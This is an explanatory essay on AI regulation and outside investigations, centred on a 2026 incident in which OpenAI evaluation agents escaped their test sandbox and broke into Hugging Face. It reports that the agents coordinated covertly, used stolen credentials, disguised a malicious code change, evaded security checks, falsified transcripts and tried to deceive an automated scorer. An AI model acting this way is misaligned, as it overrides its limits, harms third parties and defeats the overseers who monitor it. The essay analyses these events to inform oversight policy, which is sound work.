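In voluntary audits, the company chooses the auditor. European rules address this weakness by letting the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or management, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the past 12 months. The developer can object to an expert's independence. Under these rules, Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would count heavily against appointing Accenture.

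In the United States, Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California provides for a register of auditors. A register can help keep out unqualified firms, but it doesn't make auditors independent if the companies they audit still choose and pay them.

The White House's approach is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Regulators and courts could still use the accord as a record of what six large companies considered reasonable.

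### Models that stay inside the company

Many of these duties begin when a company sells a product or puts it to use. But AI developers often use their most capable models internally first, with fewer safeguards and wider access to company systems. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how four US and EU laws and proposals deal with this internal use.

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model for six months to write code for its next one. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which could include this model. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that developing a commercial product shouldn't qualify. They also point to a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which treats a general-purpose model as on the market once its developer builds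 it into a system and puts that system into service. Nobody has yet tested this interpretation in court.

Even if the Act covers an internal model, regulators may learn little about it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers submit the detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results when they place the model on the market. If a model stays internal, Kwon and Casper expect authorities to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, and to hear about serious incidents afterwards.

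SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use more directly. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state a confidential summary of their risk assessments every quarter. They must also review those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether it covers 50 engineers using a model all day or 5,000 agents running overnight.

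A quarterly summary can also be out of date when it arrives. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a developer assesses a model in January, then retrains it every day in February and connects it to new tools. The model may be much more capable by March, but the developer can treat each change as too small to report. The law requires only a summary of the assessment, not the test data, so officials cannot check it independently.

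Regulators often need information about a model to show that they have the power to ask for it. Customers and outside researchers can draw attention to a public model, but not to one they have never seen. New York requires large developers to register, so officials at least know whom to ask. California protects employees who report risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. These measures help, but neither gives officials a list of the models in use. For now, METR's agreement with Anthropic gives outsiders a better view of one company's internal models than these state laws do.

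### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested the reporting laws as well as the rules on internal use, since it began in one of OpenAI's own evaluations and one of the models involved was unreleased. Several laws require companies to report incidents:

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days at most, and less for deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure |
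| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Article 73 didn't apply, because the rules that define high-risk systems weren't yet in force. Whether Article 55 applied is less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Article 55's duties begin once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI blamed the attack mainly on an internal research model that was never released. The broader reading of "own use" may not bring that model under Article 55, since the Act also excludes testing before a model's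 release.

But the attack involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, it would have been hard to argue that Sol's part in the attack fell outside Article 55 just because another model did more. The code of practice also supports reporting, because it treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable throughout a model's life, but it can't extend the Act to models that the Act excludes.

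*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the American state laws SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the incident the paper examines. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

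Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted it met them all. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether its agents had tried to hide their actions. In August, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, which makes it easier to argue that they were deceptive. Also, the test was meant to measure the agents' hacking skills in a closed environment, not to see whether they would deceive OpenAI.

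The hardest condition is catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Arnold and Llerena consider the attack too far removed from harm on that scale. The opposing view is also reasonable, because SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one way such a catastrophe could happen. Still, a lawyer for OpenAI could plausibly have advised that no report was due in California. New York's law could not have applied in July because it takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

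A mandatory report might not have revealed much anyway. According to Arnold and Llerena, state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. Officials would not automatically have received the agents' instructions, the design of the test environment or how long OpenAI took to notice the escape. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is harmed, with a brief notice at first and a fuller account once the incident is under control. They also want officials to have the power to investigate. That seems a better design, because a company often can't know whether an agent was deceptive until someone has examined the records.

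Arnold and Llerena also criticise limits on sharing what companies report. California and New York let officials pass reports to other parts of government, but some state laws restrict sharing assessments of internal use. They give the example of findings that stay within an Illinois agency and never reach federal officials, who have more expertise in national security. The AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have a suitable agreement.

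State prosecutors used older, more general powers to investigate the attack. According to The Next Web, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena some weeks later. These powers don't depend on how an AI law defines an incident, but prosecutors can use them only after they learn of one. The victim was the first to disclose the attack publicly, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

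## What the investigations of 2026 could and could not see

State prosecutors could demand OpenAI's documents, but the most detailed outside account of how its agents behaved came from three researchers the company invited in. Their work on the Hugging Face attack is a good test of governed inspection because they published both their findings and the terms they worked under.

The attack began in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched some safeguards off. It intended to keep the agents offline and apart, but they used an internal store of software packages to message each other and reach the internet, where they found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems.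 According to OpenAI, they also downloaded four private code repositories.

### Six days on the premises

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, describe their inquiry at OpenAI. OpenAI first planned for it to last two days, but they spent six days there over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

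OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, though a "yes" would also shift some of the blame from the model to the test. The investigators answered yes. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

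The agreement left out much of the access METR had called for a day earlier. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the attack were also out of scope.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They state at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful to a reader who trusts the investigators, but it can't cover evidence OpenAI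 never showed them.

That was a serious problem at first. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data, which arrived in stages:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 that OpenAI had selected, then about 200 more | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so, with more time to read them | What kinds of message the agents sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
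| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total, most of them found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board | The order of events and the agents' large joint projects |

The investigators checked how much was missing from their transcripts by comparing them with the message board. The board contained what the agents had written to one another, and the transcripts showed which agent had written it. On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

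After the third delivery, the investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 99 to agents in the larger set, though they couldn't find the exact action for six of those. If 5% of all messages had come from agents outside the set, a sample of 100 would have had less than a 4% chance of including at most one such message. Many transcripts still had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

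The investigators' right to describe these gaps publicly may have helped to close them. On 3 August they asked for broader data, but offered to continue without it if they could state what was missing. OpenAI accepted, saying that the full data would take much longer to assemble. The investigators' next draft warned that they might have missed important events, and OpenAI then invited them back to see a fuller set of data. They learned only on that third visit that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, its report would have omitted this finding.

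### Reading transcripts with an AI involved in the attack

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at two million tokens each, one person would need about 130,000 hours to read 1,300 of them at the reading speed assumed earlier for a large operator's records. The message board added more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators then checked selected passages themselves.

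These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. An unreleased research model ran nearly all the others. Wijk and colleagues report that Sol made errors they didn't notice for some time. For instance, it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look harmless. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI reader review the case, and it suggested that Sol may have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

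The investigators saw no clear case of Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed one. OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run another developer's open-weight model on its own machines as a second reader.

Some findings depend more on Sol's judgment than others. A person can quickly check whether a message appears in a given transcript, so the coverage estimate is fairly reliable. Sol's opinion of why an agent joined the attack is much harder to check.

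### What the outside investigators added

The investigators established that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments that might help the rest.

The two reports also differ on motive. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers. But the agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

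Some evidence supports OpenAI's explanation. Sol classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The stronger evidence is that the agents already had the answers, so they had less reason to steal any.

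The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. Protecting the answers better would help against agents trying to steal them, but would do little about agents that already have the answers and are trying to deceive the scorer.

The reports also seem to disagree about the falsified records. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the agents' records, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if OpenAI means a different set of logs, but a reader can't tell from the two reports whether it does.

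The investigators also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found between three and six that had considered it, but none that did. Some of these agents thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Many agents that took part in the attack recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but this rarely stopped them. A clear channel for reporting problems would be easy to add to such tests, although nobody knows whether the agents would have used it.

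### What only OpenAI could describe

OpenAI's own report covers the period before the inquiry's dates and contains the most awkward facts about the company. Its agents had been leaving one another messages since May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, where agents were again using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the package store crashed because the agents were using it so heavily. OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access to the store, fixed several weaknesses and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face.

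According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise at the time that the message board existed or how much it mattered. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. An outside investigator would want to ask the team that noticed the problem in May whom it told. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but their remit did not include examining how the company handled the warnings or confirming the claims in its report, which they did not see before publication. The public therefore has an outside account of the agents' behaviour, but must rely on OpenAI for how the company responded.

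OpenAI reports that cheating became more common during the training that led to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded it. It also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 22% that none of its models had ever solved. These findings about the causes are plausible and fit the outside evidence, but no independent investigator has checked them against the training records, or tested OpenAI's preliminary finding that its normal product instructions and software can make such break-ins over 100 times less likely.

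Some of those tests would have required the research model, which the investigators couldn't run. OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and restricted its own researchers' access. This was a sensible precaution after such an attack, but it meant nobody could test whether the model behaved differently when given a solvable task or a way to report problems. OpenAI could have allowed a few supervised runs on an isolated machine.

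Other questions remain open because of how the evidence was stored. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any way that matters, but they can't rule it out. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the board to an outsider every hour, the investigators could have checked.

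Messages from before 6 July might also still exist. OpenAI told the investigators that it had erased them when it moved to a new copy of the package store, but it wrote in its report that it had preserved the old system's storage. A future inquiry should ask for that storage.

### Whether the investigators should have accepted

Some critics said that this inquiry should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to only some of the questions, could remove non-public information and could decline to invite the same people again. One objection was that the investigators should have withdrawn once they learned that the agents' cooperation had begun before the main period they studied. Critics also asked for powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, a public agency that can demand evidence after a plane crash, and for a law requiring AI companies to accept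 such investigations if they didn't volunteer.

Wijk and colleagues write that they knew harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI's comments also led them to change the report's emphasis and tone in places. They stand by their main claims, and argue that it is very valuable to bring in independent researchers early, while the company is still investigating.

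The critics are right about the terms, because a reader can't tell which sentences the investigators softened, and the redaction statement covers only missing information. But the investigators had no power to demand better terms, and if they had refused, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts. They also published findings that OpenAI had little reason to welcome, including a motive that differed from the company's explanation and the fact that the first transcripts it supplied covered only a small share of the activity.

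Accepting six days and a list of permitted questions was therefore reasonable for a first inquiry, but the argument for accepting gets weaker each time a company offers similar terms. If such terms become normal, a developer that offers them can claim to have had an independent investigation. Outside investigators could at least insist on choosing the dates and having a third party keep a sealed copy of the evidence.

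### What full publication would have added and risked

Publishing the transcripts, as Delangue had asked, would have let other people check the investigators' work with their own AI readers. Even the investigators couldn't recheck everything, because the evidence stayed at OpenAI. While writing away from OpenAI's offices, they added an account of an agent that seemed ready to sacrifice its own task for the others, but they could no longer confirm whether it had.

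Readers would also have seen the exact instructions. Forlini notes that ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can use unchanged or adapt. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw, but no one can check from a summary whether the wording was ambiguous.

However, the transcripts contain credentials and private data that agents took from Hugging Face, and redaction at this scale is bound to miss some. If such material appeared 10,000 times and software removed 99.9% of it, ten instances would still become public, and Hugging Face couldn't make a leaked dataset private again.

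A better first step would be to publish the message board without the credentials, the attack methods or the files that agents shared on it. The investigators identified about 63,000 messages on the board, which are short and contain far less of the models' reasoning than the transcripts do. Researchers could still use them to study how the agents organised themselves. Meanwhile, a second team of inspectors with its own AI reader would re-examine the full transcripts in private.

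Neither step would show why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July or what in training had encouraged the agents. Those answers are in staff messages, training records and the model itself, so even publishing every transcript would not have revealed them.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had reached outside organisations' systems during tests. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could contact hadn't noticed anything, so neither could have asked for an investigation.

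Anthropic's search covered 141,006 test sessions but missed others. In August it found the missed sessions, which led it to a fourth incident, from January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the company disclosed this on 9 September and engaged METR to investigate all four. A company can miss sessions in good faith, and an outsider can catch the omission by comparing the list of sessions reviewed with a separate record of the tests that ran.

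The terms were much better than OpenAI's. METR would have eight weeks, which the two sides could agree to extend. It could read transcripts from outside the periods in which the incidents occurred, and employees could share confidential information with it. METR could therefore look for a wider pattern, which the OpenAI inquiry had excluded.

METR published another study of Anthropic on 5 November, about how far AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that this study is separate from the inquiry into the incidents, but it gives an idea of what deep access can produce. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Peter Wildeford points out that the acceleration is visible only when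 unreleased models are counted, and outsiders normally have no data on those.

METR had deep access, but its published report was not easy to check. METR said Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up as well.

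That second reason is serious, but it leaves readers in an odd position. METR saw far more at Anthropic than the investigators saw at OpenAI, yet readers know that important evidence is missing in Anthropic's case. The OpenAI investigators could say that the company had removed nothing important without a note in the text.

### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI learned of a breach of the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reported it to the Australian government weeks later. The company answered questions about it at a parliamentary hearing in October 2026.

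A hearing is well suited to the questions that METR's inquiry at OpenAI left out, such as who knew about a problem, when they knew and why they waited. Politicians can ask questions without the company's approval, and the public can hear the answers. But politicians can't reconstruct a complex incident in an afternoon, and they can't tell whether an answer is complete unless someone has examined the records. An inspector could compare the testimony with the dates of OpenAI's internal alerts and messages, but she could start only after someone had reported the breach, and by then weeks had passed.
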